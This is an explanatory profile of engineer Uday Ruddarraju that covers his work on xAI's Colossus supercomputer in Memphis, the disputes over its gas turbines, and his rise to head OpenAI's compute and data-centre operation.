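# Uday Ruddarraju: from xAI's Colossus to head of compute at OpenAI

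## Who Uday Ruddarraju is and what his job involves

Uday Ruddarraju is an Indian-born computer engineer who runs compute and infrastructure at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. "Compute" means the computing capacity a company uses to train and run its AI models, and also the department that supplies it. Ruddarraju joined OpenAI in July 2025 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he was head of infrastructure engineering while it built Colossus, a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, that started with 100,000 chips in 2024. OpenAI made him chief technology officer for compute in July 2026 and put him in charge of its whole compute and infrastructure operation that October, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive* (2026).

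Most published details of his career come from his LinkedIn profile. Outlook Business' *Who Is Uday Ruddaraju?* and South First's *Hyderabad-born techie Uday Ruddarraju named new CTO of OpenAI Compute* (2026) both cite it, and other outlets give similar details without a source. A 2017 conference programme independently confirms one of his jobs. Some outlets, including Outlook Business, spell his name "Ruddaraju".

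### OpenAI, xAI and X

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, left its board in 2018 and has since become its competitor. In February 2025 he and a group of investors made an unsuccessful $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. His lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reached trial in spring 2026.

Musk started xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Its best-known product is the chatbot Grok. In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022 as Twitter and later renamed, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has renamed it twice, first to SpaceXAI and then, in October, to SpaceXSI. Ruddarraju had left seven months before the purchase.

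Stargate is the data-centre programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The partners said they planned to spend $500 billion over four years on sites in the United States.

### Why training takes so many chips

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw the images in video games, but neural networks use much the same arithmetic. Nvidia now makes most of the GPUs that companies use to train large models. A cluster is a large number of GPUs networked so that they can work on one job.

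The size of these clusters follows from the size of the job. Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. C comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip in 2024, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this kind of work, so a single one would need about 2,850 years. A hundred thousand of them would need ten and a half days if they shared the work perfectly, which they never do.

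The model also would not fit on one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, most of it for running totals that the training method keeps. At 400 billion parameters, this model would need 6.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so engineers would have to spread the model over at least 80 GPUs to train it.

They divide the work by splitting the model across neighbouring GPUs and by running many copies of the split model at once, each on a different portion of the text. At the end of a step, every copy has its own estimate of how the parameters should change. The copies exchange these estimates over the network and apply the average before beginning the next step. Usually no copy starts the next step until the slowest has finished, so one overheating chip or bad cable can delay all the others.

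This is the main difference between a training cluster and the data centre behind a shopping site. The shopping site's servers answer separate requests, so if one fails the others carry on. In a training run, one failed GPU can stop the job. If each GPU fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure about every 26 minutes, not counting faults in cables, power supplies and switches. To limit the lost work, engineers save a copy of the half-trained model at intervals (a checkpoint) and keep spare machines ready. When something breaks, they restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then.

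### What an infrastructure head answers for

Infrastructure engineers build and run the machines, networks, storage and software that all this depends on. Their work begins with electricity. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at xAI's second Memphis site in August 2025 and estimated their capacity at about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, more than many electric heaters draw. At the same ratio, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would support about 550,000 GPUs. Somebody has to find that power, bring it to the site and remove the heat. If any of these falls short, expensive chips sit idle.

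The infrastructure also includes the chips, which the company must order long before it needs them, and the network that connects them. Storage has to deliver training text fast enough to keep the GPUs busy and save checkpoints, each of which runs to terabytes for a large model. Several research teams usually want the same GPUs, as does the part of the company that serves paying users, so the infrastructure staff need scheduling software with rules for who gets which machines and when, and a way to move jobs off failing hardware.

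In a LinkedIn post on his promotion in July 2026, which Outlook Business quoted, Ruddarraju described his work as covering distributed systems (software that runs across many machines at once), hardware, manufacturing, and data-centre construction, including its civil, mechanical and electrical engineering. Entrepreneur India's *5 Things to Know About Uday Ruddarraju* gives a similar list and adds networking and storage. Neither list includes contracts, which became part of his job with the October reorganisation. According to Constantin, he told Bloomberg at the time that he would have to spend more time on the commercial side.

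His earlier title, head of infrastructure engineering, makes his duties harder to determine, because companies divide responsibility for software and buildings differently. In May 2026, xAI's *Sr. Manager, Engineering* (2026) advertised for someone to lead "physical infrastructure engineering" at its computing sites, so by then, at least, the company had a separate manager's post for the physical side. The advert doesn't show how xAI split the work in 2024, and his title alone doesn't establish that Ruddarraju was in charge of power and construction in Memphis.

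### Education and career before xAI

Ruddarraju studied computer science at the Chaitanya Bharathi Institute of Technology in Hyderabad and, according to Outlook Business, interned at Amazon Web Services while he was a student. He moved to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Minnesota, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s Ruddarraju from CBIT is OpenAI Compute CTO*.

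From 2013 to 2018 he worked at the online marketplace eBay, on what South First calls cloud platforms. This is the best-documented part of his early career outside LinkedIn. OpenStack (2017), the open-source cloud software project, listed him as a speaker at its Boston conference that May, with the title "Member of Technical Staff in Cloud". South First says he held a leadership role at eBay. If so, the role was probably technical or came later, since companies generally give that title to engineers who do not manage a department.

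The talk was about Kubernetes, a free program that places software on a group of servers and restarts it when a server fails. (Kubernetes users also call such a group a cluster, though it may consist of ordinary servers doing unrelated jobs.) An engineer describes the state the system should be in, such as twenty running copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps comparing the system with that description and correcting any difference. Ruddarraju and a colleague presented Tess Master, an eBay system that applied the same idea to the infrastructure beneath Kubernetes. According to the abstract, OpenStack's *Declarative, Cloud Native Fleet Management of Kubernetes clusters and beyond at eBay* (2017), Tess Master managed the network and machines underneath eBay's many Kubernetes clusters. It worked from models of a whole data centre, which eBay used to manage the life cycle of the equipment.

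The system was still new. Shortly before 2017 it managed seven clusters of 100 servers each, as InformationWeek's *eBay Container Management Tool Works With Kubernetes* reported, and eBay was planning a big investment in it for the coming year. eBay's whole cloud was far larger. *Continuous Integration at Scale on Kubernetes*, by eBay engineers Gajjala and Xin, put it at 201,000 virtual machines in 2017, running most of the company's traffic. It is unknown how much of this Ruddarraju worked on.

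Some of this experience is relevant to AI clusters. Kubernetes has spread to them, and SemiAnalysis asked for a solid understanding of it in a job advert for an analyst, along with Slurm, a scheduler that came out of scientific computing. Both kinds of data centre also need software to keep a large fleet of machines in a known state. But eBay's applications were mostly separate programs that could fail separately, and the accounts of his time there don't mention running one job across thousands of GPUs.

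He then joined Robinhood, whose app lets people trade shares. According to Morris, in *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*, he spent nearly six years there, starting as a staff software engineer, rising to principal engineer and ending as senior director of engineering and head of infrastructure. He probably took the last role in the second half of his time there, because Robinhood (2021) introduced Mark Seigle as its vice-president and head of infrastructure in October 2021.

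Robinhood, too, was moving to Kubernetes in these years. Its article *Building an Application Deployment Platform on Kubernetes* (2019) explains that the app had grown into a tangle of small services and that engineers needed a standard way to run them. The article does not name Ruddarraju, so crediting him with the project would be guesswork. He joined Robinhood as an engineer and left in charge of a department.

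### When he joined xAI and X

The reports seem to differ on when Ruddarraju started at xAI, and that date determines how much of the first Colossus build he was there for.

He had held the post for "just over a year" when he resigned, according to The Statesman's *xAI’s Head of Infrastructure Engineering resigns, joins OpenAI*. His last day was 7 July 2025, according to his farewell message of 8 July, which NewsX reproduced, so he would have started in the late spring or early summer of 2024.

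But in March 2025, Robison wrote in The Verge's *X's head of engineering is out* that Ruddarraju and Mike Dalton, both technical leads from Robinhood, had joined X that January. MediaPost's *X's Head Of Engineering Leaves 'Suddenly'* gives the same month, but it summarises The Verge's article, so it isn't independent confirmation. If he also joined xAI in January 2025, he spent only six months there and arrived after the first 100,000 GPUs were in place.

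The better explanation is that these are the dates of two jobs. Robison was writing about X, and added that both men's LinkedIn profiles showed them working at xAI as well. Morris likewise has Ruddarraju heading infrastructure engineering at both companies. (South First puts X among the jobs he held before xAI, which is hard to square with either date.)

His farewell message also fits the earlier start date. He wrote that when he first joined, he thought his colleagues were "absolutely nuts for thinking we could deploy 100K GPUs in 4 months", at a site that was not yet fully working. He could not honestly have written that if he had joined in January 2025. This is his own recollection, and he had some interest in saying he was there near the beginning, but he published it where his former colleagues could see it.

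The Robinhood dates provide a weaker check. He left eBay in 2018, so if he went straight to Robinhood and stayed nearly six years, he left in 2024 or just before. A stay until January 2025 would have been longer than six years. Exchange4media's *Robinhood* gives nearly seven years, but the same page has him leaving Robinhood in July 2025, the month he left xAI, so its figure deserves little weight.

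Ruddarraju most likely worked at xAI from about the middle of 2024 and at X as well from January 2025. The two companies merged that March. The month he started at xAI is uncertain, which matters because the plan he remembered allowed four months for the first 100,000 GPUs. An error of one month in his starting date would be a quarter of the planned build time.

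## Building Colossus, and Ruddarraju's part in it

Builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, so xAI looked for an empty factory to house Colossus. It considered seven or eight other sites before choosing Memphis in March 2024, and Musk made the decision in about a week. The building was a 785,000-square-foot (73,000-square-metre) plant in the south-west of the city, which the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced the project on 5 June. Many residents and city council members learned of it from the news that day or the day before.

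### 100,000 GPUs in 122 days

On 2 September 2024 Musk posted that his team had brought 100,000 H100s online over the weekend and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. He did not say when the count started. If it ended that weekend, it started about 2 May. If it ended in July, when part of the system was already running, it started in March, when xAI picked the site. The May date seems more likely, because a visiting journalist saw crews still cabling in August. Either way, the build took months, not the year and a half or more that the builders had expected.

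NVIDIA (2024), in a press release about the network, gave a second figure of 19 days from the arrival of the first rack (a cabinet of servers) to the start of training. This excludes the earlier work on the building, its power and its cooling. Some accounts have misread it as the time xAI took to install all 100,000 GPUs, which would have meant placing about 82 racks a day. NVIDIA didn't say in the release how many GPUs were running when training began, and engineers can start a job in the first finished hall while others are still filling the rest.

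xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days, by the company's own count, which Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* repeats. By June 2025 Colossus had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s, from Nvidia's next generation. That makes 230,000. xAI planned to put another 110,000 GB200s in a second data centre, Colossus 2, in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven. The original site is now often called Colossus 1, and Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of its capacity.

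### Racks, cooling, network and batteries

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) is the fullest description of the inside of Colossus. Kennedy visited during construction and again when the first halls were running. Supermicro, which made many of the servers, sponsored the article, and Musk's team had to approve the visit. The article is a better guide to what equipment was there than to how well it worked.

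Each Supermicro rack held eight servers with eight H100s each, or 64 GPUs. Eight racks formed a group of 512 GPUs with its own network equipment. Colossus had four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each.

Liquid did most of the cooling. A pump unit at the bottom of each rack pushed coolant through metal blocks on the chips and passed the heat to the building's water, which chillers outside then cooled. Fans cooled the smaller parts. A radiator in the rack's rear door cooled the fans' exhaust, so the racks added little heat to the room and xAI didn't need huge air-conditioning units. Every pump unit had a spare pump and a spare power supply, and technicians could replace a broken one without switching off the rack.

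The network had to carry the estimates that copies of a model exchange at the end of every training step. Each of a server's eight GPUs had its own 400-gigabit-per-second network card, and a ninth link served the ordinary processors, giving each server a total of 3.6 terabits a second. xAI used Ethernet, which office networks and much of the internet also use, while many supercomputers use a specialised alternative called InfiniBand. Ordinary Ethernet can send two large streams of data down the same link, where they slow each other. Nvidia, which was selling the equipment, reported that its version of Ethernet kept Colossus at 95% of the possible data rate, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. At those rates, the same exchange would take about 1.6 times as long on the standard network. Nvidia did not describe the test behind the comparison.

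Power supply was a less familiar problem. GPUs draw a lot of electricity while they calculate and less while they wait for data, and in a training run they tend to switch between the two in unison. Kennedy reports that the resulting millisecond-long spikes and drops strained the installation enough that the team added Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, to the power supply to absorb them. By May 2025 the site had 168 Megapacks.

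### Why xAI brought in gas turbines

Batteries can smooth a supply of electricity, but something still has to generate it. The first 100,000 GPUs needed about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling and other equipment included. The factory's grid connection was 8 megawatts. Dividing one by the other,

8,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per GPU ≈ 5,300 GPUs,

or about one in nineteen. Introl gives the initial supply as 15 megawatts, which would have run 10,000. With either figure, xAI would have had a hall full of idle chips if it had waited for the utility.

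xAI brought in gas turbines instead, many of them on trailers. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous online compilation of permit and court documents, lists 16 turbines in satellite images from 12 June 2024, with a combined capacity of 106 megawatts. It also records that the city utility could supply 50 megawatts by 1 August. The total, 156 megawatts, was just enough for 100,000 GPUs if every turbine ran at full capacity. In November the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company that supplies the utility, approved 150 megawatts for the site. By then xAI was doubling the cluster, and its maximum demand rose to about 250 megawatts.

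The number of turbines also rose. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project. When the mayor said only 15 were running, the center commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation.

### The dispute over permits and pollution

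xAI had no air permit for any of these turbines until July 2025. County officials said an exemption let temporary units run for up to 364 days without one, as Fortune (2025) reported. They relied on a rule for "nonroad engines", a category that typically covers construction equipment, small backup generators and lawnmowers. NAACP (2025), the civil rights organisation, argued that the federal Clean Air Act excludes turbines this large from the category. Its lawyers also pointed out that more than 364 days had passed, and on 17 June they gave xAI notice that they intended to sue. xAI replied that the units complied "with all applicable laws".

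On 2 July the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 permanent turbines with catalytic equipment to cut nitrogen oxide emissions, the Tri-State Defender reported. A satellite image from 1 July showed at least 24 turbines still there, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). When opponents appealed two weeks later, xAI called the appeal "baseless" and politically driven. It told the Memphis Flyer that it had already shut down every temporary turbine, and that the permitted ones would make the plant the lowest-emitting of its type in the country.

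The residents complained mainly about air pollution. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, which aggravates asthma, and the area already failed the federal smog standard. The mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby also had a refinery and other heavy industry around them. *xAI Colossus Memphis* quotes the appeal's estimate that the 35 turbines could emit between 1,000 and 2,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The figure for the 15 permitted turbines is 87 tons. Both figures are calculations of potential emissions, and actual emissions depend on how much the turbines ran.

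Air measurements have not settled the matter. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. xAI's lawyers said air quality had improved since then, and cited a city study that found no dangerous pollutants in three parts of Memphis, according to the Memphis Flyer. Both could be true, since air can improve across a city while getting worse downwind of one plant. The 3% rise also does not show by itself that the turbines caused it.

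In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, because the temporary turbines had gone. It did not decide whether xAI had broken the law by running them. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", the Tri-State Defender reported, and the health department said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised it that the turbines needed no permit. In January 2026 the EPA revised its rules to state that even portable turbines need permits. The groups were still challenging the Memphis permit in March 2026, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Belanger (2025) reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that the permit expires on 2 January 2027.

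Most of the fight has since moved to Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI built a gas plant to supply Colossus 2. The NAACP sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines there that had no permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten national security (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October it also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can now go ahead, but the court has not yet decided on penalties.

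The state regulator has been friendlier to the company. It approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines in March and upheld that decision in November after two days of testimony, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*. The number of temporary turbines in Southaven had reached 69 by the time the company agreed in July to remove them all by 2027, Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. In September the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action over noise and dust for residents of southern Memphis. The suit covers both data centres and the gas plant.

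### How much credit Ruddarraju deserves

xAI installed the first Southaven turbines in August 2025, the month after Ruddarraju left. He was there for most of the first year in Memphis, and the main evidence of what he did is his farewell post.

In the post, Ruddarraju recalled his disbelief at the four-month target and wrote that he was "very happy to be wrong". He was proudest of the successful training of Grok 3, the model xAI released in February 2025. He spent much of the post praising others. He called reporting to Musk the best part of the job, and agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk and his teams were "singular in what they can achieve". He thanked the infrastructure team for meeting "impossible expectations" and the researchers for their partnership. He credited himself with "a small part in shaping the future of AI Compute".

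Press reports gave him more credit. NDTV's *Elon, His Teams Are* called him "instrumental" in building Colossus, and The Statesman said he had a "pivotal role". Neither cites evidence beyond his title and the post. The post may understate what he did, since people tend to be modest and polite when they leave a job, but it doesn't support the stronger claims.

When Ruddarraju arrived, his colleagues already had a site, though not a fully working one, and were planning to fill it in four months. He therefore didn't choose Memphis, and he probably didn't set the schedule. Musk made the final choice of site and had turned down the builders' longer timetable.

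Another xAI manager, Brent Mayo, handled much of the work outside the computer halls. Mayo was the senior official responsible for building out xAI's infrastructure and spoke for the company when it bought the Whitehaven site in March 2025. Residents complained when Mayo missed a county hearing that April. In July 2025, Mayo wrote to Mississippi's regulator about plans to generate power in the state, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*.

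The suppliers can also claim some credit. NVIDIA wrote that it and xAI had built the machine together. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, described the 122-day build as a joint effort by Supermicro and xAI, and Dell was also a partner. All three companies had products to sell, but their involvement is not in doubt. Kennedy left the site struck by how many people the build had taken. Neither of these two accounts names Ruddarraju or any other xAI engineer, and nor does Musk's post of September 2024, so his absence proves little.

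Running the cluster is the part of the work that best fits his title and background. Once the racks were in, somebody had to find failed GPUs, restart interrupted jobs and keep Grok 3's training going while crews added another 100,000 chips next door. He had spent years managing large server fleets at eBay and Robinhood, and he was at xAI both when the cluster doubled in size and when Grok 3 was trained. It's reasonable to give him a good share of the credit for running the cluster, although the published accounts don't describe any particular system he designed or decision he made.

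No account of the turbine dispute describes him as responsible for the turbines. The NAACP sent its June 2025 notice to Musk, xAI and two affiliated property companies, and the county issued the permit to one of those companies. The first turbines were in place by 12 June 2024, about when he joined. But the cluster he ran depended on them, and in 2026 he said his work covered electrical engineering and data-centre construction, among other things. He may therefore have had a say in how xAI powered the site, though no document made public so far shows that he did.

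## From new hire to head of compute at OpenAI

In July 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, announced that the company had hired Ruddarraju, along with David Lau from Tesla, Angela Fan from Meta, and Mike Dalton, who had worked with Ruddarraju at Robinhood, X and xAI. Ruddarraju joined the scaling team, which builds and runs OpenAI's computing systems under Brockman. NDTV expected him to work on Stargate.

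His title for the first year was Head of Compute and Infrastructure, according to Morris. The job was narrower than the similarly titled one he got in October 2026. OpenAI already had a head of data centres, Chris Malone, who had arrived four months before him and also reported to Brockman. Ruddarraju's part was probably closer to what he had done at xAI. In an advert for a *Technical Program Manager, Compute Infrastructure*, OpenAI describes a team that runs the GPUs and clusters behind ChatGPT and supports the training of new models. The team works with cloud providers and in data centres, and brings new capacity into use as it arrives.

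### Katti and the March reorganisation

In November 2025 OpenAI hired a more senior infrastructure executive, Sachin Katti. He had spent much of his career in academia before joining Intel, where he was chief technology and AI officer for less than a year. Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025) reports that Brockman wrote that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure".

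The following March, OpenAI divided its computing effort into three groups. The Information reported that one handled the technical design of data centres, another the commercial partnerships with cloud and chip companies, and the third the day-to-day management of the sites. Katti led all three, according to *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026).

Several of the people who had started Stargate left that spring, so by July 2026 a year was a fairly long tenure for a leader in OpenAI's compute group. Peter Hoeschele, who had played a key role in starting Stargate, left first. Shamez Hemani, who worked on compute strategy, and Anuj Saharan, another compute leader, left at about the same time, according to Gardizy's *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy*. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives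 Exit and Stargate UK Pauses* reported that OpenAI thanked all three and did not plan to replace Hoeschele directly. Hoeschele moved to Meta with Hemani and Keith Heyde, another OpenAI infrastructure chief.

### Chief technology officer for compute

Ruddarraju announced his promotion on LinkedIn. Kulkarni (2026) reported it on 19 July in *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*, and South First quoted the post at length the next day.

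He wrote that over the past year his team had "worked relentlessly to bring capacity online quickly and reliably" and had done the systems and machine-learning work needed to train models such as GPT-5.6. He also wrote that OpenAI was "on a mission to build the world's largest compute footprint" so that advanced AI could reach everyone, but he didn't say how OpenAI would measure that or when it hoped to get there. The post ended by asking engineers to apply, so it was partly a recruiting advert and is better evidence of how he sees the job than of how well the first year went.

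Malone left in late August, after 17 months. OpenAI gave no reason. Some weeks earlier, he had switched from reporting to Brockman to reporting to Katti, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal. By the time he left, OpenAI had divided his work. Ruddarraju led the data-centre team, Brent Mayo ran building and delivery, and Spas Lazarov led data-centre engineering. TechRadar also listed a chief technology officer for computing capacity, whom OpenAI had appointed but would not name.

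OpenAI had replaced Malone with three people, though this made it look like four. Constantin confirmed in October that Ruddarraju was the officer OpenAI had declined to name. Ruddarraju had announced the title about five weeks before Malone left. It is unclear why OpenAI didn't name him when his appointment was already on LinkedIn and in the Indian press.

Mayo previously managed xAI's building work in Memphis. Baxtel's *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* calls him a former xAI executive, and Wayt profiled him while he was at xAI. Two people who attended a meeting in Memphis City Hall told Wayt that Mayo swore a good deal as he relayed Musk's annoyance at local opposition to the data centre. OpenAI therefore now employs two senior people from the Colossus project. Lazarov, by contrast, spent nearly 11 years on data centres at Apple, after 26 years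 at General Electric.

### Taking over from Katti

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI put Ruddarraju in charge of all its compute and infrastructure. Katti announced the same day that he was leaving "to build something new". He said his last day would be 15 November and that he would stay on as an adviser, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”*. The business managers under Katti kept their jobs.

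Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that Katti had done "an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships" and that he expected a smooth handover.

Ruddarraju said he must take on more of the commercial work, which is a big change for him. In his farewell post Katti listed nine partners: Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division, Cerebras and CoreWeave. Some sell chips, some rent out servers and some do both, and several compete with one another. OpenAI aims to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030, much of it presumably with these companies. Everything published about Ruddarraju's earlier career concerns engineering, so there is little evidence of how he will do as a negotiator. That may be one reason OpenAI kept Katti's business managers in place.

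OpenAI instead gave one of Katti's projects, GPT-Infra, to Richard Ho, its vice-president of hardware. The project, which Katti had run since July, uses OpenAI's models for work such as designing semiconductors. Ho's team built the company's first AI chip, Jalapeño. Ho argued to Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, that controlling more of the hardware could make it cheaper to run models for users.

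There seems to have been no further news about Ruddarraju since the October appointment. He did not discuss safety in the LinkedIn post or in his quoted remarks to Bloomberg.

### Building, leasing or renting

An AI company can get computing capacity most quickly by renting servers from a cloud provider, which owns and runs the building and the chips. Renting also requires the least money up front, but the provider adds its profit to the price and makes most of the design decisions.

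The company can instead lease an entire site for ten or twenty years, with a developer paying for the building and its power supply. The company has more say over the equipment, but it owes rent even if it needs less capacity than it expected. If it builds its own data centre, it has the most control but has to handle the financing, permits and delays.

OpenAI changed its preference between building and renting data centres more than once in 2026. In March, according to The Information, it had decided to rent more servers from the big cloud providers rather than build its own data centres. In July it announced a site in Georgia that it would design and develop itself. In August it agreed to a 20-year lease in Ohio, and a week later the Journal reported that OpenAI had revived its plans to lease entire facilities, with people other than Malone in charge of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms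 its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* treated this as a change of direction, and TechRadar called it a shift from construction to procurement.

That reading is too simple, because OpenAI had announced the Georgia site only a month earlier and had not dropped the project when Ruddarraju took over. The company says in a job advert for a *Commissioning Project Lead, Data Center Delivery* that it uses both partnerships and "self-built data center campuses". It seems to want more capacity than any single method can supply. Since March, it has added long leases and a site of its own to the servers it rents.

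When OpenAI rents servers, the provider has already tested the building. At OpenAI's own sites, Ruddarraju's staff must make sure that the power, cooling and control systems work together before anyone trains a model there, which the advert calls commissioning. A fault they miss could later stop thousands of GPUs at once.

### The Georgia site

OpenAI calls the Georgia site Project Camellia. It is in Effingham County, near Savannah, and will have four buildings on 1,400 acres (about 570 hectares). The local utility, Georgia Power, will supply 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026).

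Reports put the cost at either $20 billion or more than $30 billion. According to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026), county leaders used the lower figure, while Katti gave Bloomberg a higher one. The two are compatible because, as eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center* (2026) explains, $20 billion is what OpenAI plans to invest to qualify for a package of incentives, and the finished project could cost more than $30 billion. The higher figure is therefore the better one for the whole site.

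This is the first data centre whose design and development OpenAI is leading, and the company plans to publish the designs for others to use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre, and a charm offensive*. When it announced the project in July, OpenAI wrote that it still had significant work to do on the design, the financing and the "operating model". An outside company could still end up owning or running part of the site.

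OpenAI has also promised that the data centre will cut its power use when demand on the grid is high, before any shortage affects households. Ruddarraju's engineers would be largely responsible for keeping that promise, and would need software that can slow, pause or move jobs at short notice. They could save a checkpoint and stop a training run, losing little except time. Pausing ChatGPT is harder because people are waiting for answers, so the engineers would have to send those requests to another site.

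The company has also promised the county that it will pay the full cost of the electrical equipment the site needs, spend $80 million on local priorities over the life of the project, and publish an independent audit of its commitments every year. It held an open house for residents the day after the announcement. The commitments are still only promises, but Mayo and Ruddarraju have both seen in Memphis how much trouble a data centre can have with its neighbours.

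### How big the Ohio site is

The Ohio campus, PORTS-Pike, is on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, will build, own and operate it. OpenAI will be a tenant and is also an investor in SB Energy.

Some reports give the size of the campus as 10 gigawatts and others as 8. The best figure for what OpenAI is getting is 8, which is roughly what OpenAI (2026) says it has secured for computing. NVIDIA (2026) gives both numbers in its announcement of the deal, which says at least 10 gigawatts of generation will support 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. The power stations have to produce more than the computers use because cooling takes some of the electricity and the equipment that delivers it wastes some. Deutscher (2026) used the larger figure in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.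 That figure comes from the US Department of Energy, which in March announced a 10-gigawatt data centre with up to 10 gigawatts of new generation, 9.2 of them from natural gas, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

OpenAI expects only the first 800 megawatts of this capacity in 2028, mostly through grid equipment that the utility AEP already has. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction will continue until 2032. OpenAI pays for capacity only once SB Energy has finished it and made it available, but that won't help if OpenAI has planned its next model around chips that arrive a year late.

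The whole campus could cost as much as $500 billion, according to a New York Times estimate that Nelson cites in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. That equals the original budget for all of Stargate. It is about $62 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, compared with about $9 billion per gigawatt of power for the $30 billion Georgia site. The Ohio estimate probably includes the chips and the Georgia one probably doesn't, so the totals are a poor guide to which site is better value.

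### What Nvidia has guaranteed

Nvidia has promised to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI breaks its lease in Ohio and the buildings turn out to be worth less than planned. In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment there. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option on the other 3.75.

Constantin, following a report by Axios, describes the guarantee as covering lease and power payments. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes the securities filing in more detail. Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it can't, try to sell. Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall.

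Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed a building's value at $10 billion (these numbers are invented). If OpenAI defaults, nobody will take over the lease at the old rent, and SB Energy sells the building for $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the remaining $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia in such a case, but if OpenAI were insolvent, Nvidia might not recover much of it.

Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which linked the reduction to investors' worries about circular financing in the AI industry. Nvidia is helping a customer obtain buildings that the customer will fill with Nvidia's chips, so some of the demand for those chips depends on Nvidia's own credit. Most of the reduction may come from covering less of the site. If the earlier figure was for the entire campus, a guarantee on the same terms for 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts would have come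 to about $133 billion.

### Compared with the first Colossus

The sites Ruddarraju has taken over are far larger than the first Colossus, at least on paper.

| Site | Power | Multiple of the first Colossus | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 GPUs | 150 MW | 1 | 2024 |
| Ohio, first stage | 800 MW | about 5 | 2028 |
| Georgia | 3,200 MW | about 21 | 2028 to 2032 |
| Ohio, whole campus | 8,000 MW for computing, at least 10,000 MW of generation | about 53 to 67 | 2028 to 2032 |

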